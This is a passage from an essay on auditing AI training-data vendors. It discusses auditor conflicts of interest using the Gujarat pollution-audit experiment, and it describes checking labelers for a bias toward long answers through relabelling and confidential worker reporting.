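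That trust is harder to justify if the audited firm pays the auditor. Insights Association's *CIRQ Welcomes Newly Revised ISO 20252:2026 Standard* describes an institute that certifies research firms and belongs to an industry association. A certifier that fails too many firms may lose business, though this does not prove that the institute's audits are lenient.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund, and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they visited cut their pollution. A buyer of AI data could choose and pay the auditor when it wants to check a purchase. But a developer that wants a favourable report to show to customers also has a conflict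 of interest, so a regulator or another independent body should choose the auditor for public claims.

An audit can also end up checking only paperwork. A vendor could have a written policy for every step and pass, yet still deliver labels from chemists who prefer long answers. Tracing real items, interviewing workers and relabelling a sample make this less likely, because they let the auditor compare the policies with the work. The relabelling should include pairs in which the wrong answer is the longer one, since the auditor's own chemists may have the same habit. The auditor should also give employees a confidential way to report problems, because someone like Tripphahn may notice within months a problem that clients have missed for years.
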